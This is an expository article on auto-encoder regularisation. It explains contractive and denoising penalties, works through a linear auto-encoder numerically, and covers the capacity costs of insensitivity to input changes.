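# Auto-encoder regularisation as insensitivity to input changes, and what robustness costs in capacity

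## Auto-encoders and the reading of regularisation as insensitivity

An auto-encoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. Its encoder f turns an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, into a list of numbers f(x), called the code or representation. Its decoder g turns the code back into something of the same form as the input. Together they form the reconstruction map r(x) = g(f(x)). The data need no labels, because each example serves as its own target. Researchers proposed such networks in the late 1980s to reduce the dimension of data. Later researchers used them largely to learn features, discarding the decoder after training and feeding the code to a classifier or another predictor.

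Training adjusts the weights of both parts until a reconstruction loss is small. For real-valued inputs, the usual loss is the squared error ‖x − r(x)‖², summed over the training examples. In the simplest version, the encoder multiplies the input by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector and passes each result through a squashing function such as the sigmoid, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The decoder has the same form, with either its own weight matrix or the transpose of W.

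Good reconstruction is a means to a useful code, but a network can reconstruct its input perfectly and still learn a useless one. A regulariser, which is a further constraint or penalty, has to rule out such solutions.

### The copying problem

An auto-encoder can copy every input exactly if its code is overcomplete, meaning that it has more components than the input, or if the code and the input are the same size. For example, with a two-component input and a three-component code, the encoder can send (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, x₂, 0) and the decoder can drop the last number. The chapter *Autoencoders* in the textbook *Deep Learning*, by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), points out that a linear encoder and a linear decoder are enough to do this. The loss is then zero on every input, including inputs that look nothing like the training data, so the network has learned nothing about which inputs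 are likely.

Ranzato, Boureau and colleagues, in *A Unified Energy-Based Framework for Unsupervised Learning*, illustrated this with 10,000 training points along a spiral in the plane. They began with principal component analysis (PCA), which amounts to a linear auto-encoder and projects data onto the few directions in which they vary most. With one code number, PCA reconstructed well only along a straight line, which fits a spiral poorly. With two, it computed the identity function, reproducing its input, so the error was low over the whole plane. An auto-encoder with two inputs, twenty hidden units and two outputs, trained on reconstruction error alone, also came close to computing the identity.

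The traditional way to constrain an auto-encoder is a bottleneck, a code smaller than the input. But wide codes had worked well in related methods, and researchers wanted a constraint that would work with them too. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in the review *Representation Learning*, interpret such regularisers generally as a way to make the representation "as 'constant' (insensitive) as possible with respect to changes in input". Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, apply this idea to the reconstruction map as well as the encoder.

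### Measuring sensitivity

The Jacobian of a map measures how sensitive its outputs are to its inputs. It is the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, so the entry in row j and column i is the rate at which output j changes when input i changes and the other inputs are held fixed. For a non-linear map, the Jacobian varies with the input.

Suppose that an encoder has two inputs and two outputs, and that its Jacobian J at some point has the rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). If both inputs increase by 0.1, each output rises by 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.1, so the code moves as far as the input did. If one input increases by 0.1 and the other decreases by 0.1, the outputs change by 0.02 and −0.02, so the code moves only a fifth as far as the input. The factors 1 and 0.2 are the singular values of J, the amounts by which the map stretches or shrinks small changes along its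 principal input directions, which here are the two diagonals of the plane. The strong shrinking along one diagonal can't be seen by looking at the entries of J one at a time.

The Frobenius norm summarises the matrix in one number. Its square is the sum of the squared entries, 0.36 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.36 = 1.04, which always equals the sum of the squared singular values, here 1 + 0.04. Adding small independent random noise of variance σ² to each input moves the code by an expected squared distance of about σ² times the squared norm.

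The Frobenius norm is a single number, so it doesn't show how sensitivity varies with direction. A map that multiplies every small change by 0.72 has the same norm as the encoder above, but a decoder can undo it with one multiplication. Undoing the encoder above means magnifying one diagonal fivefold, along with any error in the code. This is why *Contractive Auto-Encoders* (Rifai, Vincent and colleagues, 2011) examines the singular values of its trained encoders as well as the norm.

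### Why the code does not become constant

If insensitivity were the only aim, an encoder could achieve it trivially by giving every input the same code, which makes its Jacobian zero everywhere. Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011), who penalised the squared Frobenius norm of the encoder's Jacobian in *Learning invariant features through local space contraction*, call the result a "useless constant representation". The decoder can then return only one output. Under squared error, the best such output is the average of the training data, which for pictures of handwritten digits is a grey blur.

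The reconstruction loss prevents this, because the decoder cannot reconstruct two different training examples correctly from the same code. How strongly it does so depends on the direction of the change relative to the shape of the data. If a digit in a 784-pixel image slides slowly upwards, each position is a point in a 784-dimensional space, and together the positions trace a curve, with the amount of shift as its only coordinate. The curve bends because a pixel brightens and darkens again as strokes pass over it. If the digit also rotates, the curve becomes a surface. The manifold hypothesis is that real data lie near thin, curved regions like these, called data manifolds. The directions along the manifold at a given point are its tangent directions. For the sliding digit, the tangent direction is the pattern of pixels that brighten and darken as the digit moves up a little. Nearly every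 other direction, such as random speckle over the whole picture, leads away from the data.

Neighbouring examples on the manifold need codes that differ enough for the decoder to distinguish them, so, as Alain and Bengio argue, the derivatives along the manifold must stay large. There are no training examples to distinguish off the manifold, so the encoder can become insensitive to those directions with almost no increase in reconstruction error. Even if the regulariser penalises sensitivity equally in every direction, the training data determine which directions lose it. PCA is the simplest case, with a derivative at every point of 0 in the directions it discards and about 1 in those it keeps. A non-linear encoder can be sensitive to different directions at different points, which lets it follow a curved manifold.

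The argument is a heuristic that depends on the manifold hypothesis. Data scatter around a manifold, which may consist of several pieces of different dimension. An exact model of a manifold would have some non-zero singular values and some zeros, but Bengio and colleagues expect a smooth network to have large and small ones instead. There is also a loophole, because multiplying the encoder's output by 0.001 and the decoder's input by 1,000 makes the code a thousand times less sensitive without changing the reconstruction. Rifai and colleagues closed it by making the decoder use the transpose of the encoder's weights, so the encoder's weights cannot shrink while the decoder's grow.

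### The account by volume

The review also gives another account of regularisation, which it credits to Ranzato, Boureau and LeCun, in *Sparse Feature Learning for Deep Belief Networks*. This account starts from a comparison with probabilistic models. A probabilistic model's total probability over all possible inputs is one, so making some inputs more likely makes others less likely. Reconstruction error has no fixed total. Training can lower it on the examples and everywhere else too, which is what happens when a network copies its input. Ranzato, Boureau and LeCun supply the missing constraint with a penalty on the code. If the code can carry little information, few inputs can be reconstructed from their codes, and the region of low error has to be small.

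K-means clustering, which represents each input by the nearest of N prototypes, shows the principle in its simplest form. The code is the number of the prototype and carries at most log₂ N bits, about 4.3 for the twenty prototypes fitted to the spiral. Only those twenty prototypes are reconstructed without error. The error was a little bumpy, but it was low along the spiral and high elsewhere, without any term that raised it away from the data.

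The two accounts agree for K-means, whose code is also constant except where one prototype takes over from the next. But they can disagree. The loophole with the factor of 1,000 gives a code with tiny sensitivity from which the decoder can still reconstruct every input perfectly, so it satisfies the insensitivity account numerically but not the volume account. Conversely, PCA with one code number reconstructs only a line of inputs well, but if we multiply the code by ten and have the decoder divide by ten, the code is highly sensitive along that line.

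The sensitivity of the reconstruction map r connects the accounts. Let x be a training example that the network reconstructs exactly. If the input moves from x by a small step δ, the reconstruction moves by about J_r δ, where J_r is the Jacobian of r at x, so the new error is about the length of δ − J_r δ. If r hardly changes in that direction, the error is nearly as large as the step. For example, if J_r shrinks δ to 0.2 of its length without changing its direction, a step of length 0.1 leaves an error of about 0.08. So a reconstruction map that is flat in most directions around the data confines low error to a small volume, at least near the data.

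Neither account is a theorem about auto-encoders in general. *Autoencoders* describes the link between sparsity and the probability budget as intuitive rather than mathematically exact. Bengio and colleagues warn that reconstruction error can vanish at a low point of the density between two clusters as well as at a peak, so a well-reconstructed input need not be a likely one. The volume account suits the sparsity penalties it was made for, which hold most components of the code at or near zero. The insensitivity reading leads more directly to the contractive penalty, which acts on derivatives, and to denoising, which trains the network to restore corrupted inputs. The two accounts overlap somewhat, because a sigmoid unit with an output near zero is on the flat part of its curve, so sparse codes also tend to be insensitive.

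### Code, reconstruction and classifier

"Insensitive" can describe the code, the reconstruction, or the output of a classifier that takes the code as input, and writers on auto-encoders easily switch between these meanings. The chain rule distinguishes them. If the encoder has Jacobian J_f and the decoder has Jacobian J_g, the Jacobian of the reconstruction with respect to the input is J_r = J_g J_f. For the output of a classifier c applied to the code, it is J_c J_f.

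The reconstruction's sensitivity to an input change is the product of the encoder's and the decoder's sensitivities, so one factor can cancel the other. If the encoder shrinks a change to a hundredth and the decoder magnifies it a hundredfold, the code is insensitive but the reconstruction is fully sensitive. The encoder may also pass on an irrelevant change at full strength and the decoder may flatten it, which makes the reconstruction robust but leaves the change in the code. Rifai and colleagues raise this second problem against denoising, where the encoder and decoder share the work of becoming robust and no term in the objective sets the encoder's share. They wanted only the encoder, as the first stage of a classifier, so they argued for penalising the code's sensitivity directly. Their argument is sensible, but it doesn't establish that a less sensitive code classifies better, because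 the classifier's weights can magnify a small difference in the code or disregard a large one.

A classifier may even need to be insensitive in directions where an auto-encoder must be sensitive. When a digit shifts upwards, the code must change so that the decoder can put the strokes in the right place, but the predicted label should stay the same. Rifai, Dauphin and colleagues use this difference in *The Manifold Tangent Classifier*. They assume that different classes lie on separate manifolds with few data in between. From the Jacobian of a trained encoder, they extract the tangent directions, which are those to which its code responds most, and train a classifier to be insensitive to small moves along them.

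### Two senses of capacity

Insensitivity reduces capacity, but "capacity" has two meanings. Code capacity is the number of inputs a code can distinguish, measured in bits or effective degrees of freedom. Model capacity is how complicated a function the network can represent, and the number of parameters is often used as a rough measure of it. Hinton and Zemel separate the two in *Autoencoders, Minimum Description Length, and Helmholtz Free Energy*, where they count the bits needed to send a data set to a receiver. Each example needs bits for its code and for correcting its reconstruction. The decoder's weights need to be sent only once, and Hinton and Zemel neglect those bits because they assume the data are plentiful.

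Either capacity can be large while the other is small. The linear network that copied two inputs into three code numbers has twelve weights and can compute only linear functions, yet its code distinguishes every point in the plane. *Autoencoders* describes the opposite case, in which the code is a single number but the encoder and decoder are extremely powerful. The encoder could assign the i-th training example the code i, and the decoder could look the example up. For 50,000 training images, the index takes less than 16 bits. The network would reconstruct the training set perfectly without learning anything about what the images have in common. The chapter adds that this exact scenario does not occur in practice, but Bank, Koenigstein and Giryes (2020), in a survey of auto-encoders, also warn that a network with a one-unit bottleneck can still overfit if the encoder and decoder are strong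 enough.

The number of parameters does not determine the capacity of the code either. Twenty K-means prototypes distinguish twenty regions of the input space. Twenty binary units, each on for inputs on one side of a hyperplane and off for inputs on the other, need about as many parameters but can distinguish up to 2²⁰ regions (over a million) if the space has at least twenty dimensions.

A penalty on sensitivity changes the code but not the size of the network. Bengio and colleagues describe the contractive penalty as reducing the effective degrees of freedom of the representation around each point, which one can interpret as the number of directions in which the code still responds appreciably. Whether this also removes bits depends on how precisely the code can be read. With unlimited precision, shrinking a range of inputs to a tenth of its size keeps different inputs distinct. If the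 code can be read only in steps of 0.01, an input between 0 and 1 yields about 100 distinguishable codes (6.6 bits) at a sensitivity of 1 and about 10 (3.3 bits) at a sensitivity of 0.1.

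## A linear auto-encoder worked through with numbers

If the encoder and decoder are both linear, one can solve the training problem by hand and see how much sensitivity a regulariser removes in each direction. Suppose the inputs have four uncorrelated components with mean zero and variances 4, 1, 0.25 and 0.01. The encoder multiplies the input by a 4 × 4 matrix W, without biases or a squashing function, and the decoder multiplies the code by the transpose Wᵀ. The reconstruction is then r(x) = Mx, where M = WᵀW. Without a regulariser, W can be the identity matrix, in which case the network reproduces every input exactly.

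The four axes in this example can stand for the principal directions of any centred data set with these variances. Every data set has uncorrelated principal directions, which PCA finds, and rotating the coordinates to line up with them changes neither the squared error nor the Frobenius norm.

### One small problem per axis

The entry m_ji, in row j and column i of M, is how much of input i ends up in output j. Because the inputs are uncorrelated, their contributions to the expected squared error add. Input i contributes its variance times (1 − m_ii)² for the part missing from its own output. It also contributes its variance times the sum of m_ji² over all j ≠ i for the parts that leak into other outputs.

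Leakage increases the error without reducing the encoder penalty. The Jacobian of a linear encoder is W at every input, and the squared Frobenius norm of W equals the sum of the diagonal entries of M, so the penalty depends only on those entries. The best M is therefore diagonal, and the problem splits into four, each with one unknown, s. The network reconstructs the component x as sx, so s is the share of the component that it keeps. This share can't be negative, because each diagonal entry of M is a sum of squared weights.

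With a penalty of weight L on the encoder's squared Jacobian norm, an axis of variance v contributes

v(1 − s)² + Ls

to the objective. The derivative, −2v(1 − s) + L, is zero at s = 1 − L/(2v). If that number is negative, the best allowed share is zero, so

s = max(0, 1 − L/(2v)).

For L = 0.4, the shares are 0.95, 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The encoder multiplies each axis by the square root of its share, so the singular values of its Jacobian are about 0.97, 0.89, 0.45 and 0. The encoder is least sensitive along the axes where the data vary least, as the insensitivity interpretation predicts.

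Which component varies least depends on the units of the inputs, however. If someone records the fourth component in units ten times smaller, its variance becomes 1 and the network keeps 0.8 of it instead of nothing. A penalty on sensitivity treats a one-unit change as equivalent on every axis.

Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, proved the general version of this result, including for codes smaller than the input. They also connected the cut-off to probabilistic PCA, a model that generates data from a few hidden Gaussian variables and adds noise of equal variance to every axis. Probabilistic PCA discards any direction whose variance is below the noise variance, so it discards the same directions as the auto-encoder when the noise variance equals L/2. The two methods shrink the remaining directions by different factors.

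### Penalising the reconstruction instead

The Jacobian of the reconstruction map is M, so its squared Frobenius norm is the sum of all squared entries of M. Leakage now increases both the error and the penalty, and the problem splits by axis as before. With a penalty of weight n, each axis contributes

v(1 − s)² + ns²,

which is smallest at s = v/(v + n). For n = 0.2, the shares are about 0.95, 0.83, 0.56 and 0.05.

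Adding noise to the input leads to the same formula. Suppose the network receives x + ε, where ε is independent noise of variance n on each axis, and must return the clean x. The error on one axis is x − s(x + ε) = (1 − s)x − sε, and its expected square is v(1 − s)² + ns². The equivalence is exact at any noise level for a linear map, but Alain and Bengio derive it for non-linear maps only in the limit of small noise.

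The formula for these shares is much older than auto-encoders. In *Optimal Linear Baseline Models for Scientific Machine Learning*, DeLise, Loh and colleagues (2025) derive the best linear denoiser for general data and noise. They point out that without a bottleneck it is the Wiener filter, a classical method for recovering a signal from a noisy measurement. The filter keeps a larger share of components with a higher signal-to-noise ratio. With a bottleneck of two code numbers, the best denoiser in the four-axis example would keep 0.95 and 0.83 of the two strongest axes and none of the other two.

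### Why one penalty cuts and the other shrinks

With L = 0.4 and n = 0.2, the two penalties give nearly the same results on strong axes. When v is large, v/(v + n) is close to 1 − n/v, which equals 1 − L/(2v) because L = 2n. The results differ on weak axes because the two penalties increase at different rates as the share rises from zero.

On the axis of variance 0.01, the error is 0.01 if the network keeps nothing. Keeping a share of 0.05 lowers the error by about 0.001. The encoder penalty for that share is 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, about twenty times the reduction in error, but the reconstruction penalty is only 0.2 × 0.05² = 0.0005, about half the reduction.

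As the share kept of an axis with variance v rises from zero, the error initially falls at a rate of 2v per unit of share. The encoder penalty rises by L per unit from the start, so an axis with a variance below L/2 (0.2 in the example) isn't worth keeping. The reconstruction penalty grows with the square of the share, so its rate starts at zero and it is always worth keeping some small share.

The two penalties depend on different powers of the share because the weights are tied. If the encoder multiplies an axis by w, the decoder multiplies it by w again, so the reconstruction retains a share w² of the input along that axis. The encoder penalty measures only the encoder's squared sensitivity, which is also w² and so proportional to the share. The reconstruction penalty measures the squared sensitivity of the whole map, w⁴, which is negligible when w is small.

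PCA keeps either all of an axis or none of it, so every share is 0 or 1. One can think of it as applying a fixed penalty for each axis in use. Keeping a smaller share of an axis doesn't reduce the penalty, so the network may as well keep all of any axis it uses.

Shrinking an axis also affects the code differently from cutting it off. With the encoder penalty, the third component is still in the code at 0.45 times its original size. If nothing disturbs the code, a new decoder or a classifier could recover the component exactly by multiplying it by 2.24. The fourth component is cut off, so no decoder can recover it.

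### Errors and effective degrees of freedom

The sum of the shares, which statisticians call the effective degrees of freedom of a linear map, is a natural measure of how much of the input space the network still reproduces. Copying four components gives 4, PCA with two components gives 2, and an axis with a share of 0.2 counts as a fifth of a direction. For the linear case, this gives a precise meaning to the phrase that Bengio and colleagues use about contractive auto-encoders. The sum does not give the number of bits that the code carries.

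| | Shares of the four axes | Effective degrees of freedom | Error on clean inputs | Error with noise of variance 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.80 |
| PCA, two components | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Encoder penalty, L = 0.4 | 0.95, 0.80, 0.20, 0 | 1.95 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Reconstruction penalty, n = 0.2 | 0.95, 0.83, 0.56, 0.05 | 2.39 | 0.095 | 0.48 |

On clean inputs, the reconstruction penalty gives less than half the error of the encoder penalty. Most of the difference comes from the axis of variance 0.25, which contributes 0.16 to the error under the encoder penalty and about 0.05 under the reconstruction penalty. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the network with the reconstruction penalty keeps more degrees of freedom. If we raise n to about 0.46, its degrees of freedom fall to 1.95, the same as under the encoder penalty, and its clean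 error rises to 0.26, compared with 0.22 under the encoder penalty.

With tied weights, the encoder penalty is L times the sum of the shares, so using it gives the lowest clean error for a given number of effective degrees of freedom. The reconstruction penalty is instead optimal for recovering clean inputs from noisy ones, so the last column of the table has its lowest value in the last row. That value, 0.48, is the noise variance times the effective degrees of freedom (0.2 × 2.39), because v(1 − s)² + ns² equals ns at the best share.

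Neither error measures how useful the code will be. An axis with little variance can carry the information a classifier needs to predict the label. *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (Esser, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) gives a two-axis example.

### The scale loophole

The results for the encoder penalty depend on the weights being tied. If the decoder has its own matrix, scaling the encoder by 0.001 and the decoder by 1,000 again lets the network avoid almost all of the penalty while copying its input without error. The squared norm of the encoder's Jacobian is then 4 × 0.001² = 0.000004, so at L = 0.4 the penalty, and therefore the whole objective, is 0.0000016. The best tied solution has an objective of 1.00, the sum of its error of 0.22 and its penalty of 0.4 × 1.95 = 0.78. Smaller encoder weights bring the untied objective even closer to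 zero without reaching it, so it has no minimum, and training can approach perfect copying at any value of L.

The reconstruction penalty has no such loophole, because it depends only on the product of the two matrices. For the same reason, it does not constrain how sensitive the code is to the input. DeLise and colleagues note that inserting any invertible matrix, followed by its inverse, between the encoder and the decoder leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

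Instead of tying the weights, one can penalise the squared weights of both matrices. On a single axis, let the encoder multiply by a and the decoder by b, with ab = 0.8. The squares add up to 1.6 if a = b = 0.894, but to more than 64 if a = 0.1 and b = 8. For a given share s = ab, the sum a² + b² is smallest when a = b, where it equals 2s, so a weight of L/2 on each matrix gives the same shares as the tied encoder penalty. Kunin and colleagues proved that the encoder is the transpose of the decoder at every point where the gradient of this objective is zero. They trained networks on synthetic data with twenty components and a ten-number code, and the two matrices converged to each other's transposes only when the penalty acted on both separately, not when it acted on their product.

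Even then, the code is not unique. Rotating it, and reversing the rotation in the decoder, changes neither the reconstruction nor the sum of squared weights, so each code number can still mix several axes. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) removes this freedom by giving each code number a different penalty weight. Each share is still one minus the ratio of a penalty weight to a variance, but each code number now corresponds to one principal direction, in order of variance.

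### Weight decay and noise during training

The Jacobian of a linear encoder is its weight matrix, so penalising its squared norm, as in this example, is the same as weight decay, the common practice of penalising the sum of squared weights. Rifai and colleagues point this out and add that a linear encoder can contract its input only by having small weights. The linear case therefore can't show whether a Jacobian penalty has any advantage over weight decay. Testing that requires a non-linear encoder, whose sensitivity can change from one input to another.

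Weight decay and input noise can produce the same share on a single axis. *Learning Dynamics of Linear Denoising Autoencoders* (2018) gives the condition, which in the notation used here is L/2 = vn/(v + n). For noise of variance 0.2, the matching values of L on the four axes are about 0.38, 0.33, 0.22 and 0.02, so no single L matches the noise on all of them. Noise acts like a weight decay that weakens as the variance of the axis falls.

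Noise and weight decay also differ in how quickly the network learns. With tied weights that start close to zero, the weight on an axis grows under gradient descent at a rate proportional to v with noise, and to v − L/2 with weight decay. On the axis of variance 0.25, these rates are 0.25 and 0.05, so learning starts five times more slowly with weight decay. On the axis of variance 0.01, the rate with weight decay is negative, and the weight shrinks to zero. *Learning Dynamics of Linear Denoising Autoencoders* likewise finds that weight decay prolongs the initial period of slow learning for every axis, while noise has no effect on learning time.

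Noise doesn't guarantee that the network learns the weak axes. The weight on the axis of variance 0.01 initially grows 400 times more slowly than the weight on the axis of variance 4. If training stops early, the network may have kept almost nothing of the weak axis, even though the formula gives it a share of 0.05.

### Finite samples and bottlenecks

The calculations so far average over all possible inputs and noise, but real training sets are finite. *Impact of Bottleneck Layers and Skip Connections* (Ham, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) works out what this changes for linear denoisers. It considers N training examples with d components each, where d is larger than N, and one noisy copy of each example. The clean data lie in a subspace of low dimension r, and the code has k numbers.

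If k is at least r, the network can map every noisy training example exactly to its clean version. A network that does this has fitted the particular noise in the training set, so the noise no longer acts as the averaged penalty ns². Many matrices fit the training set equally well, and Ham and colleagues analysed the one with the smallest norm.

Its error on new examples has two parts. One is distortion of the clean signal. A direction that the network drops contributes all its energy, and a direction that it keeps contributes a fraction (1 − s)². The share s again has the form of signal divided by signal plus noise. The other part is noise that passes through the map, and it is approximately

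(noise variance per component) × d/(d − N) × (sum of the shares kept).

The sum of the shares, the effective degrees of freedom, is now multiplied by a factor that depends on the size of the training set. The factor is about 1.1 when d is ten times N, 2 when d is twice N, and 11 when d is 1.1 times N. Near d = N, the matrix of noisy training examples has some singular values close to zero. Fitting the examples involves dividing by these values, which greatly magnifies the noise in new inputs.

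A wider bottleneck reduces the distortion but lets more noise through, so the best width depends on the ratio of d to N. Ham and colleagues ran experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, which they reduced to rank 100. Narrower bottlenecks sometimes gave lower test errors, particularly where d was only a little larger than N. The error still peaked near d = N even when the bottleneck was too narrow to fit the training set exactly. A linear auto-encoder trained on clean images, which is equivalent to PCA, showed no such peak.

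Ham and colleagues also studied a skip connection, which adds the input directly to the output, so the encoder and decoder only need to predict the noise and subtract it. This makes the peak much smaller, because the term containing d/(d − N) has an extra factor of 1/d. But a code with k numbers can then cancel noise in at most k of the d directions, so at least a fraction 1 − k/d of the noise remains, which is most of it when the bottleneck is narrow.

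## The contractive penalty on the encoder

For a linear encoder, penalising the Jacobian is the same as weight decay. The two differ for a sigmoid encoder, because each unit's sensitivity then depends on the input as well as the weights. Rifai and colleagues designed the contractive auto-encoder for sigmoid units. Their working hypothesis was that a good representation of a likely input should hardly change when the input changes very slightly.

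Training minimises the sum, over all training examples x, of

reconstruction loss at x + λ‖J_f(x)‖²,

where J_f(x) is the Jacobian of the encoder at x and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. The weight λ does the job of L in the linear example. In the experiments, the encoder and the decoder both ended in sigmoids and shared their weights. The loss was the cross-entropy, −Σᵢ [xᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − xᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ)], which suits pixel values between 0 and 1.

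The obvious alternative was to penalise the Jacobian of the reconstruction. Rifai and colleagues wanted the code itself to be insensitive to input changes, and they also give a practical reason against this alternative in the technical-report version of their paper. The network could satisfy such a penalty by flattening its decoder, which may make the reconstruction error harder to reduce.

### The penalty for one sigmoid layer

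Unit j of the encoder first computes a weighted sum of the inputs, its pre-activation aⱼ = Σᵢ Wⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ. Its output is hⱼ = 1/(1 + e^(−aⱼ)). The slope of the sigmoid at that point is hⱼ(1 − hⱼ), so by the chain rule

∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ = hⱼ(1 − hⱼ)Wⱼᵢ.

Squaring these derivatives and adding them over all inputs and units gives

‖J_f(x)‖² = Σⱼ (hⱼ(1 − hⱼ))² ‖Wⱼ‖²,

where ‖Wⱼ‖² is the sum of the squared weights leading into unit j.

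The penalty takes little computation because the network already has the outputs hⱼ from encoding the example, and the squared weight norms take one pass over the weight matrix. With 784 pixels and 1,000 units, that pass takes 784,000 multiplications, as many as the encoder needs for its weighted sums. According to Rifai and colleagues, the penalty and its gradient take about as much computation as the reconstruction error and its gradient.

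The formula holds only for a single layer. The Jacobian of a deeper encoder is a product of one matrix per layer, and the norm of a product doesn't split into a sum over units. Goroshin and LeCun (2013), in *Saturating Auto-Encoders*, call the computation cumbersome for deep networks. Rifai and colleagues avoided it by training one layer at a time, each on the codes of the layer below. One can also estimate the squared norm by averaging ‖J_f v‖² over random vectors v. If the components of v are independent with mean zero and variance one, the expected value is ‖J_f‖², and each sample needs only one directional derivative.

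### Small weights and saturated units

Each term of the penalty is a squared slope times a squared weight norm, so the network can lower it by reducing either factor. The slope of a sigmoid unit with activation h is h(1 − h), which is 0.25 at h = 0.5 and 0.0475 at h = 0.95. Because the slope is squared, moving a unit from 0.5 to 0.95 cuts its term about 28-fold without changing the norm of its weights. Getting the same reduction from the weights would mean dividing them all by 5.3, which would also weaken the decoder's output because the decoder uses the same weights.

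A unit with an output near 0 or 1 is saturated, which means it is on a flat part of its curve. Large weights help a unit to saturate, so the contractive penalty can favour the large weights that weight decay discourages. For a unit with one input, no bias and a training example at x = 1, a weight of 1 gives an output of 0.73 and a derivative with respect to x of 0.20. A weight of 6 gives an output of 0.998 and a derivative of 0.015. Increasing the weight from 1 to 6 therefore makes the weight decay penalty 36 times larger and the contractive penalty about 180 times smaller.

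However, the larger weight makes the encoder more sensitive at x = 0, where the derivative is 1.5, compared with 0.25 for the smaller weight. The objective does not penalise this because it evaluates the Jacobian only at training examples, and none lies at x = 0. A contractive code can therefore be nearly constant around each example and change abruptly between examples, rather like the code of K-means.

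### Saturated codes and sparse codes

Rifai and colleagues point out that sparse codes of sigmoid units also tend to be contractive, because outputs near zero come from the flat left end of the curve. Contractive codes need not be sparse, however, because the slope h(1 − h) is the same at 0.95 as at 0.05. The contractive penalty pushes a unit towards whichever end is nearer, so units end up mostly saturated but not necessarily off. The share of saturated units that Rifai and colleagues report includes outputs both below 0.05 and above 0.95, so it does not measure sparsity alone.

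Arpit, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Why Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn Sparse Representation?*, give conditions under which a penalty of this kind produces sparsity. Their proof assumes inputs with mean zero, unit variance and no correlations. The penalty has to push the average pre-activation down, which it does if the slope of the activation function never decreases as the pre-activation rises. Softplus, a smooth curve that is flat on the left and approaches a straight line on the right, meets this condition. The sigmoid doesn't, because its slope decreases past the midpoint. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a contractive sigmoid code may still be sparse, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

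The rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its pre-activation if that is positive and zero otherwise. It meets the condition, but its slope is constant on either side of zero: 0 below and 1 above. The penalty therefore has no gradient with respect to the bias, and Arpit and colleagues warn that sparsity may be poor in practice.

Goroshin and LeCun found the same dependence on the activation function with a more direct regulariser, which penalises the distance from each pre-activation to the function's nearest flat region. When the function was flat only around zero, the penalty became the usual sparsity penalty on the absolute values of the code. When the function was flat at both ends and linear in the middle, the penalty pushed the code towards binary values.

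On binary images of digits, the second version did not prevent the network from copying its input. A network can pass each pixel to its own unit and scale the weights so that black and white fall in the two flat regions of the unit's activation function. It then reconstructs every binary image and incurs no penalty.

A contractive auto-encoder with shared weights and sigmoid outputs can avoid the penalty in nearly the same way. Suppose each pixel has one unit with a weight of 20 and a bias of −10, and the decoder uses the same two numbers. A white pixel (x = 1) produces a unit output of 0.99995 with a derivative of 0.0009, and the decoder returns 0.99995. Black pixels behave symmetrically. Only intermediate greys are reconstructed poorly, so a pixel of 0.3 comes back almost black. Training may not find this solution, because the penalty on such a unit rises as its weight grows from zero and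 falls only after peaking at a weight of about 3. A network that starts from small weights therefore has to pass through higher penalties to reach it. But the example shows that a network can be insensitive at the training points and still reconstruct many other inputs.

### How equal pressure spares the directions of the data

The squared Frobenius norm of J_f weights all input directions equally. For any complete set of perpendicular unit directions u₁, u₂, … in the input space, it equals ‖J_f u₁‖² + ‖J_f u₂‖² + …, so a given reduction in squared sensitivity lowers the penalty by the same amount in any direction.

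Making the code less sensitive to the input raises the reconstruction error much more in some directions than in others. Suppose the neighbours of a training example differ from it by about 1 along a direction t and by about 0.01 along a direction n. If the code stops responding to t, the decoder has to return the same output for all these neighbours, with squared errors of around 1. If it stops responding to n, the squared errors are around 0.0001. The penalty falls by the same amount in both cases, so minimising the objective removes almost all of the response to n and keeps much of the response to t. If t is a tangent direction of the data manifold and n leads away from it, the code ends up most sensitive along the manifold.

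This is the same cut-off as in the linear example, except that it depends on the variation among neighbours instead of the variance of the whole data set. The sigmoid also lets the sensitive directions change from place to place, as a curved manifold requires. Row j of the Jacobian at x is the weight vector Wⱼ multiplied by the slope of unit j at x. Saturated units have slopes near zero, so the code responds mainly along the weight vectors of the units that are unsaturated at x. Different units may be unsaturated at another example, which changes the directions along which the code responds.

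The penalty also contracts the code along the tangent directions, though less than in other directions. Rifai and colleagues present the whole argument as a hypothesis and devised two measurements to examine it.

### Singular values and contraction curves

For the first measurement, they trained the models on CIFAR-bw, a grey-scale version of the CIFAR-10 photographs. They then computed the singular values of the encoder's Jacobian at each validation example and averaged the spectra. The contractive auto-encoder had fewer large singular values than the other models, and its spectrum fell more steeply. Denoising auto-encoders came second. The spectra of plain auto-encoders and those with weight decay were not concentrated in a few large values.

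The steep drop in the singular values is more informative than their low level. The penalty depends only on the sum of their squares, so many moderate values can give the same penalty as a few large ones. The concentration in a few large values must therefore come from how the penalty interacts with the data and the sigmoids. Saturation probably accounts for part of it. On average, about 86% of the code's 1,000 units were saturated, leaving about 140 that can respond strongly to changes in any one example.

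A steep spectrum shows that the code is sensitive to only a few directions, but one has to look at the singular vectors to judge whether these are the right ones. In "The Manifold Tangent Classifier", Rifai and colleagues displayed the leading singular vectors for several data sets. For handwritten digits they mostly resembled small shifts and rotations, and for news stories the addition or removal of related words. This supports the hypothesis, although it rests on visual inspection.

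The second measurement covers points further from the data. Rifai and colleagues took a validation example, chose a random point at distance r from it, and divided the distance between the two codes by r. The contraction curve plots the average of this ratio against r. An encoder that multiplied every input by a small number would have a flat curve.

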